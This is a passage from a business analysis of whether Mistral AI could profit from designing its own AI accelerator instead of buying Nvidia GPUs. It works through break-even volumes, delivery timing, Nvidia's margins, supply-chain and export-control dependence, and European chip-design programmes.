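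A custom chip may be slower or faster than a GPU, so it is simpler to count the GB300s it replaces. The middle value for the fixed cost is half a billion dollars, the figure industry sources gave Cherney and Seetharaman (2026) for *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say*. The low and high values, $315 million and $800 million, come from the itemised estimate for a first chip.

The savings come from SemiAnalysis' tests. Google's Ironwood served an open model 19% more cheaply than Nvidia's B200, and 19% of a GB300's lifetime cost would be about $16,000. At slow response speeds, an outside customer saved about 33%, or $27,000. OpenAI's Jalapeño produced about as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's Rubin, so it saved almost nothing. The low value of $8,000 is halfway between Jalapeño's result and Ironwood's 19%.

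| Fixed design cost | Saving of $8,000 per GPU replaced | Saving of $16,000 | Saving of $27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $315 million | 39,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| $500 million | 63,000 | 31,000 | 19,000 |
| $800 million | 100,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |

If Mistral's chip merely matched Nvidia's cost per token, it would never break even.

The same calculation can be done in dollars, which is useful because GPUs get more expensive and more powerful with each generation. If designing the chip cost $500 million and using it saved 19%, Mistral would have to replace GPUs with a lifetime cost of $2.6 billion to break even. If the saving were 9.5%, it would have to replace $5.3 billion worth.

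### From megawatts to chips

Mistral states its targets in megawatts, and the number of accelerators in a megawatt depends on how much equipment one counts with each.

| Power per accelerator | Basis | In 200 MW | In 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 kW | Jalapeño with its host computers | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| 1.8 kW | GB300 in its rack | 111,000 | 556,000 |
| 2.4 kW | 44 MW for 18,000 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel | 82,000 | 409,000 |
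| 3 kW | Assumption for Rubin in its rack | 67,000 | 333,000 |

The figure from Bruyères-le-Châtel is the most useful because it is Mistral's own and allows for storage, networks and other equipment outside the racks. At that rate, 31,000 GB300s used only to serve tokens need about 76 megawatts.

Much of Mistral's capacity won't be available for a chip of its own design. The two French sites, which total 54 megawatts, will have their chips long before Mistral could design one. If the "thousands" of Vera Rubin GPUs in the agreement with Microsoft means 10,000, they will use about 30 megawatts.

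Other tenants who rent GPUs to run their own software will probably need Nvidia hardware too. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, Mensch said these tenants include AI laboratories, some of which were asking for a lot of capacity. He said Mistral had to ration access and gave priority to its own customers.

Mistral doesn't publish how it divides its capacity. The next table assumes that a quarter of what remains goes to tenants who want GPUs, and that training and research take half of the rest.

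| | 200 MW target | 1 GW target |
|---|---|---|
| Two French sites | 54 MW | 54 MW |
| Microsoft's Rubin GPUs | 30 MW | 30 MW |
| Other tenants who want GPUs | 29 MW | 229 MW |
| Training and research | 43.5 MW | 343.5 MW |
| Left for serving tokens | 43.5 MW | 343.5 MW |
| GB300s that an own chip could replace | 18,000 | 141,000 |

At 200 megawatts, Mistral would break even only with the cheapest design and the largest saving. At one gigawatt, it would break even with every combination of cost and saving in the earlier table. The middle case would break even at a total capacity of about 290 megawatts.

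Half may be too high a share for serving tokens, since Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill on serving customers. If the share were a third, the gigawatt would still have room for 94,000 replacement chips, enough in all but the worst case.

The bigger doubt is whether Mistral will build the gigawatt at all. The orders from its five anchor customers are limited evidence of demand, because two of the five have reasons to support Mistral beyond needing the computing power. Stanciuc points out that ASML is also an investor in Mistral, so its order is weaker evidence of open-market demand than one from an unconnected company would be. The other, Caisse des Dépôts, is a French state institution.

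### When the chips would arrive

If Mistral started a project in January 2027 and moved at OpenAI's pace, it would not have large numbers of chips until mid-2030, too late for its target of 200 megawatts in 2027.

That date also means most of the gigawatt would already be filled with other companies' chips. If Mistral grows steadily from 200 megawatts at the end of 2027 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, it will add about 267 megawatts a year and have 867 by mid-2030. Of the remaining 133 megawatts, about 50 would be for serving tokens, enough for Mistral's own chips to replace 20,000 GB300s. So even if Mistral meets its target, the middle case doesn't break even by the end of 2030. At the same rate of growth, it would break even in spring 2031.

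Interest pushes the date back further. Mistral would spend the design money about four years, on average, before the savings arrived. At 9% a year, the rate on Broadcom's chip notes for Anthropic, $500 million grows to about $705 million in that time. That raises the break-even volume to 44,000 chips, which Mistral would reach in summer 2031. It could reach that volume sooner if it also replaced old GPUs, since the first ones at Bruyères-le-Châtel will be about five years old by then.

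Nvidia releases a new data centre product about once a year. Rubin is the product for 2026, Rubin Ultra is planned for 2027, and Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is planned for 2028. A Mistral chip that arrived in quantity in 2030 would compete with Feynman or its successor.

In CoreWeave's early tests, Rubin's tokens cost about a third less than the GB200's at moderate speeds. If Feynman improves on Rubin by as much, a chip whose tokens cost 19% less than Feynman's would have to produce them for 46% less than Rubin. Mistral's engineers would have to aim for that in 2027, when they could measure only Rubin.

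A delay in Nvidia's schedule would help Mistral, but there was little sign of one in late 2026. Nvidia announced in November that Vera Rubin had shipped and that its plans for later products were on track. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists five cloud companies, including Microsoft and Google, that were already receiving Vera Rubin racks.

### Nvidia's margin and what it can do with it

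Nvidia's gross margin is the best financial argument for a custom chip. It was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which means that for every $100 of sales, Nvidia spent about $25 on the direct costs of making its products.

This puts a rough ceiling on what Mistral could save by avoiding Nvidia's margin. If the whole $60,000 that Mistral borrowed per GPU went to Nvidia, the hardware would have cost about $15,000 to make. A design partner with a 50% margin would charge $30,000 for the same hardware, saving Mistral $30,000. But part of the money goes to server builders and other suppliers with much lower margins, and a small buyer pays more for memory than Nvidia does. The $27,000 in the break-even table is therefore close to the most Mistral could expect to save, unless its design were much better than Nvidia's as well as cheaper.

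Gross margin also leaves out the cost of design. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research for all its products as well as sales and administration, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or about 8% of revenue. If Mistral spent $500 million on a design and made 31,000 chips, the design would add about $16,000 to the cost of each chip.

Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter. That probably wouldn't help Mistral justify its own chip. If the margin is falling because Nvidia is paying more for memory and manufacturing, Mistral would have to pay more too, and if it is falling because Nvidia is charging less, a custom chip would save Mistral less.

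Nvidia has announced a prefill GPU and licensed Groq's technology, so a specialised Mistral chip would have to beat more than a general-purpose GPU. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, where Mistral and many other developers publish their open models. The purchase could help Nvidia get new models running well on its hardware from the day they are released.

Supply may be an even greater advantage for Nvidia. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. At $44,000 each (the $60,000 less the middle saving), 31,000 Mistral chips would cost about $1.4 billion, less than half a percent of the $390 billion. Foundries and memory makers therefore have little reason to put Mistral first.

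### Can a cheaper chip cost more?

Nvidia argues that buyers should compare the cost of tokens, not the price of chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, argued that a competitor's chip could be too expensive even if it were free.

By Mistral's numbers, a GB300 costs $82,700 over four years, of which about $60,000 is hardware and $23,000 is electricity, space, staff and other running costs. A free chip with the same running costs would produce cheaper tokens if it did at least 28% of the GB300's work, so on cost alone, Huang's argument holds only for chips slower than that.

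Nvidia's argument is stronger when a company can't get more electricity, because a slow chip then takes the place of a fast one. Suppose Mistral sells tokens for twice what they cost on a GB300. Each GPU brings in $165,000 over its life and earns $83,000 in profit. A free chip would have to bring in $106,000 to earn the same profit, so it would have to do 64% of the GB300's work. But Mensch told Kharpal that chips and memory were scarce in 2026, while Europe had enough electricity. If he is right, Nvidia's argument applies less to Mistral than to an American company waiting for a grid connection.

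Companies that buy or build custom chips reply that their chips are often better on Nvidia's own measure, and Ironwood's results against the B200 support that claim. A custom chip also doesn't have to outperform GPUs on every model, because its owner can use it for the work it does well and leave the rest to GPUs, as Meta does.

Tan, whose company Broadcom sells the design work, argues for custom chips on grounds of control as well as cost. He told Axios that a company "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU" for something so important. The desire for control can justify a chip that never breaks even.

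Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) reports that most companies working on their own chips still use Nvidia's, partly because Nvidia's total cost of ownership can be lower. These companies evidently find custom chips cheaper for some work and GPUs cheaper for other work. This makes Mistral's break-even of 31,000 chips harder to reach, because only the work that suits its own chip counts towards it.

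### What would change the answer

Each row of the next table changes the middle case in one way. The calculations leave out interest, and the costs of failure and sharing are assumptions.

| Case | Fixed design cost | Saving per GPU replaced | GPUs to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | $500 million | $16,000 | 31,000 |
| First two tape-outs fail | $700 million | $16,000 | 44,000 |
| Own chip is busy 45% of the time, GPU 60% | $500 million | −$5,000 | Never pays |
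| One other company shares the design | $250 million | $12,000 | 21,000 |
| Nvidia cuts its price by 10% | $500 million | $10,000 | 50,000 |
| Nvidia cuts its price by 30% | $500 million | −$2,000 | Never pays |

The table allows $100 million for each failed tape-out, to cover masks, prototypes and another half-year of engineers' pay, but Mistral would lose more money from the delay. Suppose the chip stays competitive for two years, from mid-2030 to mid-2032, and Mistral installs enough to replace 41,000 GB300s each year. It then saves $1.3 billion, against a design cost of $500 million. If two failures delay the chip by a year but Nvidia's products arrive on time, Mistral saves only about $660 million, and the design cost rises to $700 million. Delays are common even at companies with far more money, as Ma and Liu reported of Microsoft's programme in *Microsoft's AI Chip Effort Falls Behind*.

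Mistral's chip loses some of its advantage if it sits idle more than the GPU it replaces would have. This is likely, because spare custom chips are hard to rent out. If the GPU would have been busy 60% of the time, the custom chip has no advantage once it is busy less than about 49% of the time. Mistral could avoid this by buying only enough custom chips for its steady demand and using GPUs for the peaks, though it would then replace fewer GPUs.

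Sharing the design helps the most, reducing the break-even volume by a third. This holds even though the saving in the table is $12,000 instead of $16,000, on the assumption that the chip fits Mistral's models less well when another company has a say in it.

Samsung might be able to arrange such a chip, since it has invested in both Mistral and Anthropic and manufactures chips for other designers. In September, *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대* (박, 2026) described Mistral as a possible future chip customer for Samsung. It also reported that the two would extend their cooperation to Samsung's memory, foundry and logic businesses, which in context means using Mistral's AI in those businesses. Neither company has announced a chip for Mistral, and Anthropic might not want to share a design with a competitor.

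A discount from Nvidia would leave Mistral better off and weaken the case for designing its own chip. A 10% discount would save $6,000 per GPU, or $600 million if Mistral bought 100,000 GPUs while building toward a gigawatt of capacity. That is more than the middle estimate for the cost of designing a chip, and Mistral would avoid the risk of designing one. Nvidia could give one customer this discount and still earn a gross margin of about 72% on the sale.

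But Nvidia doesn't need to do so while it can sell everything it makes. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, raised the company's growth forecast for its next financial year from 70% to 75%. Mistral would have more leverage if the market weakened.

### What Mistral can afford

A $500 million chip design would cost Mistral about €430 million at the autumn exchange rate. That is 43% of the €1 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026, and 14% of the €3 billion it raised in September. At the high estimate of $800 million, a design would take 69% of that revenue or 23% of the funding round. Mistral could pay for one design with the money it has raised, but it couldn't easily pay for a new one every two years until its revenue is several times larger.

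Mistral also has other uses for the money, which it raised for research, computing capacity and international growth. At the price of Mistral's last purchase, $500 million would buy about 8,300 GB300s, nearly half as many GPUs as the company has at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral could use them within months to train better models or serve customers, whereas a chip design would earn nothing until 2030.

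Over two competitive years, the chip would save Mistral $1.3 billion, worth about $890 million when discounted at 9% to the design period. If the chip failed completely, Mistral would lose its $500 million investment. It would therefore need at least a 56% chance of success to expect a profit, even if it built the full gigawatt and kept growing afterwards. That is a high chance to expect of a company's first chip, given SemiAnalysis' view that first-generation chips are generally not competitive.

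## Whether a chip of its own would make Mistral independent

A chip of its own would free Mistral from Nvidia's prices and waiting list, but Mistral would still depend on American software, Asian factories and memory from South Korea or the United States. If the US government stopped Nvidia from selling to France, it could probably stop Mistral's own chip too. Independence is therefore a weak reason for the project, even though Mistral markets itself as the independent choice.

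Mensch argued for a custom chip only on grounds of cost, and talked about independence when he discussed data centres. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* he said that some customers treat their dependence on tokens as a critical supply chain problem. Because Mistral owns capacity in Europe, it can offer defence and manufacturing companies a service "fully under our control". He called this "fully independent token generation".

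That claim is reasonable for running the service but not for the hardware. Fortune (2026) called silicon a missing piece of the sovereign AI puzzle. An American cloud provider can cut off a company's access to a model overnight. If Nvidia stopped supplying Mistral, the GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep working, probably for years, though Mistral would miss software updates and slowly run out of spare parts. The immediate damage would be to its growth. Mistral has already dealt with the more sudden danger of losing cloud access by owning its data centres.

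### What Mistral would still have to buy

| What the chip needs | Main suppliers | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA | Siemens EDA has a German owner and about 13% of the market |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Synopsys, Cadence, Arm | Arm is British, but Japan's SoftBank owns most of it |
| Manufacturing on an advanced process | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | No European company offers it |
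| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Very little |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | None |
| Machines that print the circuits | ASML | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones |

The 13% for Siemens EDA comes from The Innovator, which also lists some European strengths further down the chain. The Dutch company ASM International has about 55% of the market for machines that deposit layers one atom thick, and Austria's EV Group has 56% of the market for machines that bond wafers together. Foundries and memory makers buy these machines and Mistral would not, so Europe's strongest companies in the chain supply Mistral's suppliers rather than Mistral itself.

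German ownership of Siemens EDA would not protect Mistral from American rules. Siemens develops much of its chip design software in the United States. In May 2025 the US government told all three big chip design software companies, including Siemens EDA, to stop serving customers in China without a licence. It lifted the restriction about six weeks later, during trade talks.

Europe's factories can't yet make the kind of chip Mistral would want. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with three European companies, but it will use processes of 12 nanometres and above, while OpenAI's Jalapeño uses a 3-nanometre process. Intel's plant in Ireland is more advanced, but Intel is American. Mistral could design for an older process, as Skymizer did with its HTX-301, and accept a slower or less efficient chip.

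Memory would be harder to replace than the foundry, because a chip designed around high-bandwidth memory (HBM) doesn't work without it and only three companies make it in large quantities. Even a contract with one of them, SK Hynix, would leave Mistral dependent on Taiwan, since TSMC makes the bottom layer of SK Hynix's newest memory stacks.

### Export rules

The US claims authority over many chips that other countries design and make. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American export licence if it was produced with American software or equipment, as almost every advanced chip is.

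Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, learned in 2020 that a chip design is of little use without a factory to make it. Huawei designed phone processors that competed with the best in the world, and TSMC manufactured them. The US changed its export rules that year, and TSMC stopped deliveries in September. Huawei still had its designs and engineers, but it did not release another advanced phone with its own processor until 2023. A Chinese foundry made that processor on an older process.

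Mistral is in much less danger than Huawei, because France is an American ally and Huawei is a special target. US rules have not stopped Mistral from buying Blackwell GPUs or ordering Vera Rubin. But American policy towards Europe has not been entirely settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. It exempted France and Sweden, where Mistral has its sites, but not Poland or Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

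Another rule from January 2025 would affect Mistral more directly if it designed a chip. It requires foundries to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. The presumption doesn't apply if the designer has American approval, or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be restricted. The rule as published treats designers from allied countries favourably, so a French company should qualify. Still, Mistral or its design partner would have to handle paperwork that Nvidia handles today.

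Chinese accelerators are not an easy alternative either, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could itself break American export rules.

### Small buyers in a shortage

The shortage of chips and memory that Mensch described in May hurts a small chip designer more than a buyer of finished systems. Nvidia has already reserved factory capacity, packaging and memory, and sells Mistral complete machines. If Mistral had its own chip made, it or its partner would have to secure each of these separately, and would have nothing to install if any one was missing.

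Mistral would have little bargaining power with TSMC because its order would probably be small. If it bought 31,000 chips, the middle estimate for breaking even, and each was as large as Jalapeño, about 64 would fit on a standard wafer. If 50 of those were usable, Mistral would need about 620 wafers. TSMC can process roughly 17 million a year across all its factories, so it could easily fit the order in, but losing Mistral as a customer would barely affect it.

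If each chip had 216 gigabytes of HBM, as Jalapeño does, the chips would need about 6.7 million gigabytes in total. OpenAI's first phase needs over 30 times as much. Memory makers sell far in advance, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already taken its whole output for 2026. A chip designer therefore has to reserve memory before knowing whether its chip works. OpenAI can persuade others to share that risk, but Mistral would probably have to pay in advance.

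Mistral has gained priority with suppliers before by buying more. Lacroix complained that small buyers can't get 64 GPUs on time, but his own company now orders thousands and has Nvidia as a shareholder. If Mistral designed its own chips, it would again be a small customer, this time of the companies that manufacture them.

A design partner could solve part of this. Broadcom's customers, for example, benefit from the manufacturing supply it has already secured. But if Mistral chose Broadcom, it would depend on another American company for deliveries as well as engineering.

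| Event | Mistral buys Nvidia GPUs | Mistral has its own chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia raises prices or serves others first | Mistral pays or waits | Mistral can use its own chip for inference |
| The US bars AI chip exports to France | No new GPUs | Probably no new chips |
| TSMC's factories in Taiwan stop | Few or no new GPUs | The same, unless Samsung or Intel makes the chip |
| Memory runs short | Nvidia's contracts give some protection | Mistral or its partner has to compete for memory |
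| The supplier ends software support | Mistral has to manage with old software | Mistral can maintain its own |

The first and last rows are real advantages, but both concern Nvidia's commercial decisions. Mistral could get some of the same protection by keeping its models ready to run on AMD's GPUs, at a small fraction of the cost of developing its own chip.

### Is the supply chain balanced?

Mensch does not seem very worried about foreign hardware. Kharpal pointed out that Taiwan makes the chips, American companies design them and South Korea dominates memory, and said this seemed unlikely to change. Mensch replied that it would not change in the short term and was "not that much of a problem". He called the trade in hardware "fairly balanced" because the supply chain is so intertwined. His examples were ASML in Europe, TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, the factories in the United States, Nvidia,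 and a growing number of new chip designers.

Mensch thinks the real imbalance is in digital services, for which he said Europe pays the US $250 billion a year. American companies reinvest that money in research at home, so the gap grows. He would start with European cloud providers, which create a market for hardware. Once that market is large enough, Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC would have a reason to build a factory in Europe.

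Mensch is right that no country can make an advanced AI chip alone. TSMC needs ASML's machines, and ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep them running. This gives Europe a serious threat to hold in reserve, since it could cut off all three.

But only the Dutch government and the EU could make that threat, and they are unlikely to risk a trade war over one company's chip order. Europe's control over ASML is also weaker than it looks, because the company makes the light source, a key part of its most advanced machines, in San Diego. The US has used ASML's position to advance its own policy more effectively than Europe has. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one of those machines to a Chinese customer, but it let the licence expire after American lobbying, and ASML never shipped the machine.

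Mutual dependence doesn't prevent disruption either. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen, made its silicon in Europe and packaged it in China, so each side needed the other. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company. China responded by blocking exports from its packaging plant in China, and within weeks carmakers were warning that they might have to stop production.

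The European Commission is much more pessimistic than Mensch. In *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a presentation from the Commission's technology department, Ceccarelli (2026) puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100% and lists export controls, supply disruptions, pricing and lock-in as a structural vulnerability. Both views can be right, since Mensch was talking about the whole chain and Ceccarelli about the finished chips, racks and systems in European data centres. Mistral buys those finished products, so Ceccarelli's description fits its position better.

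Mensch's own argument about money also applies to hardware. Most of the cost of owning a GB300 is the purchase price, and much of that goes to Nvidia, which does most of its research in the US. When a European customer buys tokens from Mistral, a good part of what Mistral spends to produce them still leaves Europe. Mensch could fairly answer that Mistral also sells software and services, which require little spending on chips and fund research in Paris.

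Nvidia and ASML own shares in Mistral, so Mensch would also be unlikely to publicly call the chip supply chain a threat, though he may still be right.

### Chinese developers and restricted supply

In China, developers have turned to other chips because they can't get the ones they want. The US barred Nvidia's best AI chips from China in October 2022 and tightened the rule a year later. It blocked sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Chinese government also pressed its companies to use domestic chips. Because the rules change so often, even a slow chip is worth having if its supply is secure.

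| Company | Own chip | Known use of domestic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its T-Head unit announced the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026 | Training smaller models, and cloud customers |
| Baidu | Kunlun family, with the M100 for inference planned for 2026 and the M300 for 2027 | A cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips in 2025 |
| ByteDance | An inference chip in development, according to Reuters in February 2026 | Less clear; it has been one of Nvidia's largest Chinese customers |
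| DeepSeek | None announced | Huawei's Ascend chips, mainly for inference |

The Information reported that by September 2025 Alibaba and Baidu had begun to use their own chips for some training but still relied on Nvidia for their most advanced models. Both had started developing chips years before the American restrictions, so they already had designers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, disputed the accuracy of the Reuters report about its chip.

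The performance gap was large. In 2025, Chinese state television showed figures that put Alibaba's chip roughly level with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had deliberately weakened the H20 to satisfy the export rules, giving it about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, though its memory is fast and it is decent at decode. Nvidia has since released Blackwell and Rubin.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips and, by SemiAnalysis' 2025 estimate, has about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of a 72-GPU Nvidia rack, but it draws about four times as much power. China can accept that because it has plenty of electricity. According to Mensch, electricity is available in Europe too, but it is expensive.

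The switch has also caused delays. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference, and the model missed its planned launch in May 2025, according to the Financial Times. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much it could serve. It expected to cut the price once Huawei's next systems arrived in volume later in the year.

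Chinese companies had enough people who could design chips, but their main problems were manufacturing and memory. Chinese foundries can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they have to print fine patterns in several steps on older ones, which costs more and ruins more chips. Since December 2024, the US has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Mistral would own the design of its chip, but it would still have to rely on other countries for manufacturing and memory.

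Chinese developers also compete largely with one another, under the same restrictions, and have a government that steers customers towards domestic hardware. Mistral competes with companies that can buy all the Nvidia GPUs they can afford, so its customers would notice if it chose a slower chip to gain independence.

The Chinese experience does support having a tested alternative. DeepSeek could keep serving its models on Huawei's chips because engineers had already ported the models. If American policy towards Europe changed, Mistral would benefit from having software that ran on several kinds of chip, including any from European start-ups that had reached production by then.

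### What Europe is paying for

In August 2026, Mistral AI introduced European Compute Units, which give customers access to data centres that Mistral builds in return for a commitment over several years. Mistral aims to combine enough demand to pay for sites that no customer could support alone. The chief executives of ASML and Amadeus, a Spanish travel technology company, endorsed the initiative. The announcement doesn't commit Mistral to a chip of its own, but it fits Mensch's plan of building the market first, since a European chip company would have customers if that market grows.

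The EU has started to pay for chip design. On 4 November 2026 it launched the European Chip Design Platform, which the European Commission's *€525 million investment set to drive new generation of European chip design* describes as a way to create new design companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU launches €525M platform to back European chip design start-ups*, reports that €285 million of the €525 million comes from the EU budget and €240 million from participating countries. Grants take up €440 million, and the other €85 million pays for the platform.

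Companies on the platform get cloud access to design software and licensed blocks, along with design support and manufacturing capacity. These are among the hardest things for a small designer to get. The Belgian research centre imec leads the partners that run the platform. An early start-up can apply for up to €100,000 for a first prototype, and a more advanced company for up to €16 million to bring a chip to market.

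These sums are small next to the cost of a data centre accelerator. The largest grant is about $19 million, roughly half the assumed price of one set of masks and less than 4% of the cost of a $500 million design. All the grants together come to about $510 million, enough for one such chip. The platform serves start-ups and small companies, and Mistral's revenue is well above the €50 million that the EU normally allows a small company. Mistral is more likely to benefit indirectly, if the programme helps a chip designer it might buy from.

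European companies earn less than 1% of the world's chip design revenue, according to a European Commission figure that Stanciuc reports. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) describes a new association, EFSA, which wants to remove the bureaucratic barriers that kept companies without factories out of the Chips Act, the EU's main programme of public support for chips.

France presented its own plan, Stratégie électronique 2035, on 1 December. It favours chips for AI that uses less energy and relies on FD-SOI, a French speciality that reduces wasted power by placing a thin insulating layer under the transistors. Lausson (2026) notes in *La France a un plan pour s'imposer dans les puces pour IA* that the government had already announced the €550 million budget in May, and that a factory in Taiwan will still make the plan's flagship processor. FD-SOI works well in cars, sensors and other low-power devices,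 but today's versions are too coarse for a data-centre chip that could compete with Nvidia's. The strategy therefore offers little direct help with the chip Mistral would need.

### The Tech Creators Summit

A day later, President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted a summit at the Élysée Palace. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) lists eight participating companies as "Tech Creators": Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Some coverage suggested that all eight would design chips. The headline of Libnanews' *IA industrielle* (2026), for example, states that eight European groups want to design their own chips.

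Mistral is not one of the companies behind the chip project, according to the Élysée's list of who is doing what. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that list as follows:

- BMW and Siemens, with Airbus and ASML, will create large chip design centres for cars, aircraft and robots.
- Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity in Europe for advanced AI models.
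- Mistral and Airbus will use AI to work on low-emission aircraft.
- Mistral, BMW and Siemens will develop AI models for designing vehicles and simulating their safety.

Mistral's name appears on a joint statement calling for large AI projects and better computing infrastructure. That is probably why some reporters attributed every project to every company.

The chip project is still vague. Kitson (2026), in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*, describes a single design centre that would combine the needs of the robotics, defence, aerospace and car industries and produce its first designs by 2028. The idea came from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI. *Europäische Industrie plant gemeinsamen KI-Chipentwickler für Luftfahrt* calls it a new European company, while the Élysée refers to several centres. Private investors are supposed to pay for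 it, but Kitson reports that the summit's projects had no final funding plans. Snabe's wider blueprint is non-binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026).

Pooling demand would spread the fixed cost, but it would produce a different kind of chip from the one Mistral needs. A processor in a car has to run a fairly small model on little power, survive heat and vibration, and stay available for a decade or more, whereas a data centre accelerator has to serve a model like Large 4 to thousands of users. Mistral could supply small models for the car chip without gaining an alternative to its Nvidia GPUs.

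The project could still help Mistral later by training European engineers and giving them experience of finishing a chip, since Mistral would need to hire such people. The Commission is also working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in AI and semiconductors. If a first design does appear in 2028, it will come too late to affect a chip Mistral began in 2027.

### What ASML and Samsung have promised

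ASML is now Mistral's investor, customer and partner. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) lists ASML with Airbus and BMW as a partner in an AI system for industrial engineering, which covers design, simulation and production. But ASML sells machines to foundries and memory makers and doesn't decide whose chips they produce, so while it can introduce Mistral to TSMC, it can't reserve wafers there.

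Samsung could offer much more, because it manufactures chips for others, packages them and makes HBM. It would be the obvious company for Mistral to approach if Mistral wanted to avoid using a separate supplier for each step. ByteDance apparently had the same idea, since Reuters reported that its talks with Samsung covered access to scarce memory as well as manufacturing.

Under an agreement announced in September 2026, Samsung will use Mistral's services, including the Mistral Large model, across its semiconductor business. Evertiq's *Samsung partners with Mistral AI to advance chip infrastructure* (2026) reports that the two will develop customised models that run inside Samsung's own facilities, so that sensitive data stays there. Samsung wants the models to find defects, adjust equipment and raise the share of memory and logic chips that are usable. The announced terms don't include Samsung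 making a chip for Mistral or supplying it with memory.

Mistral and Samsung reportedly discussed supply when Mensch visited Samsung in April. Samsung invested in Mistral in September, so it has some interest in Mistral's growth, but it could still put larger customers first in a shortage. To rely on Samsung for its own chip, Mistral would need a contract that reserved manufacturing, packaging and memory for particular dates, and neither company has announced one.
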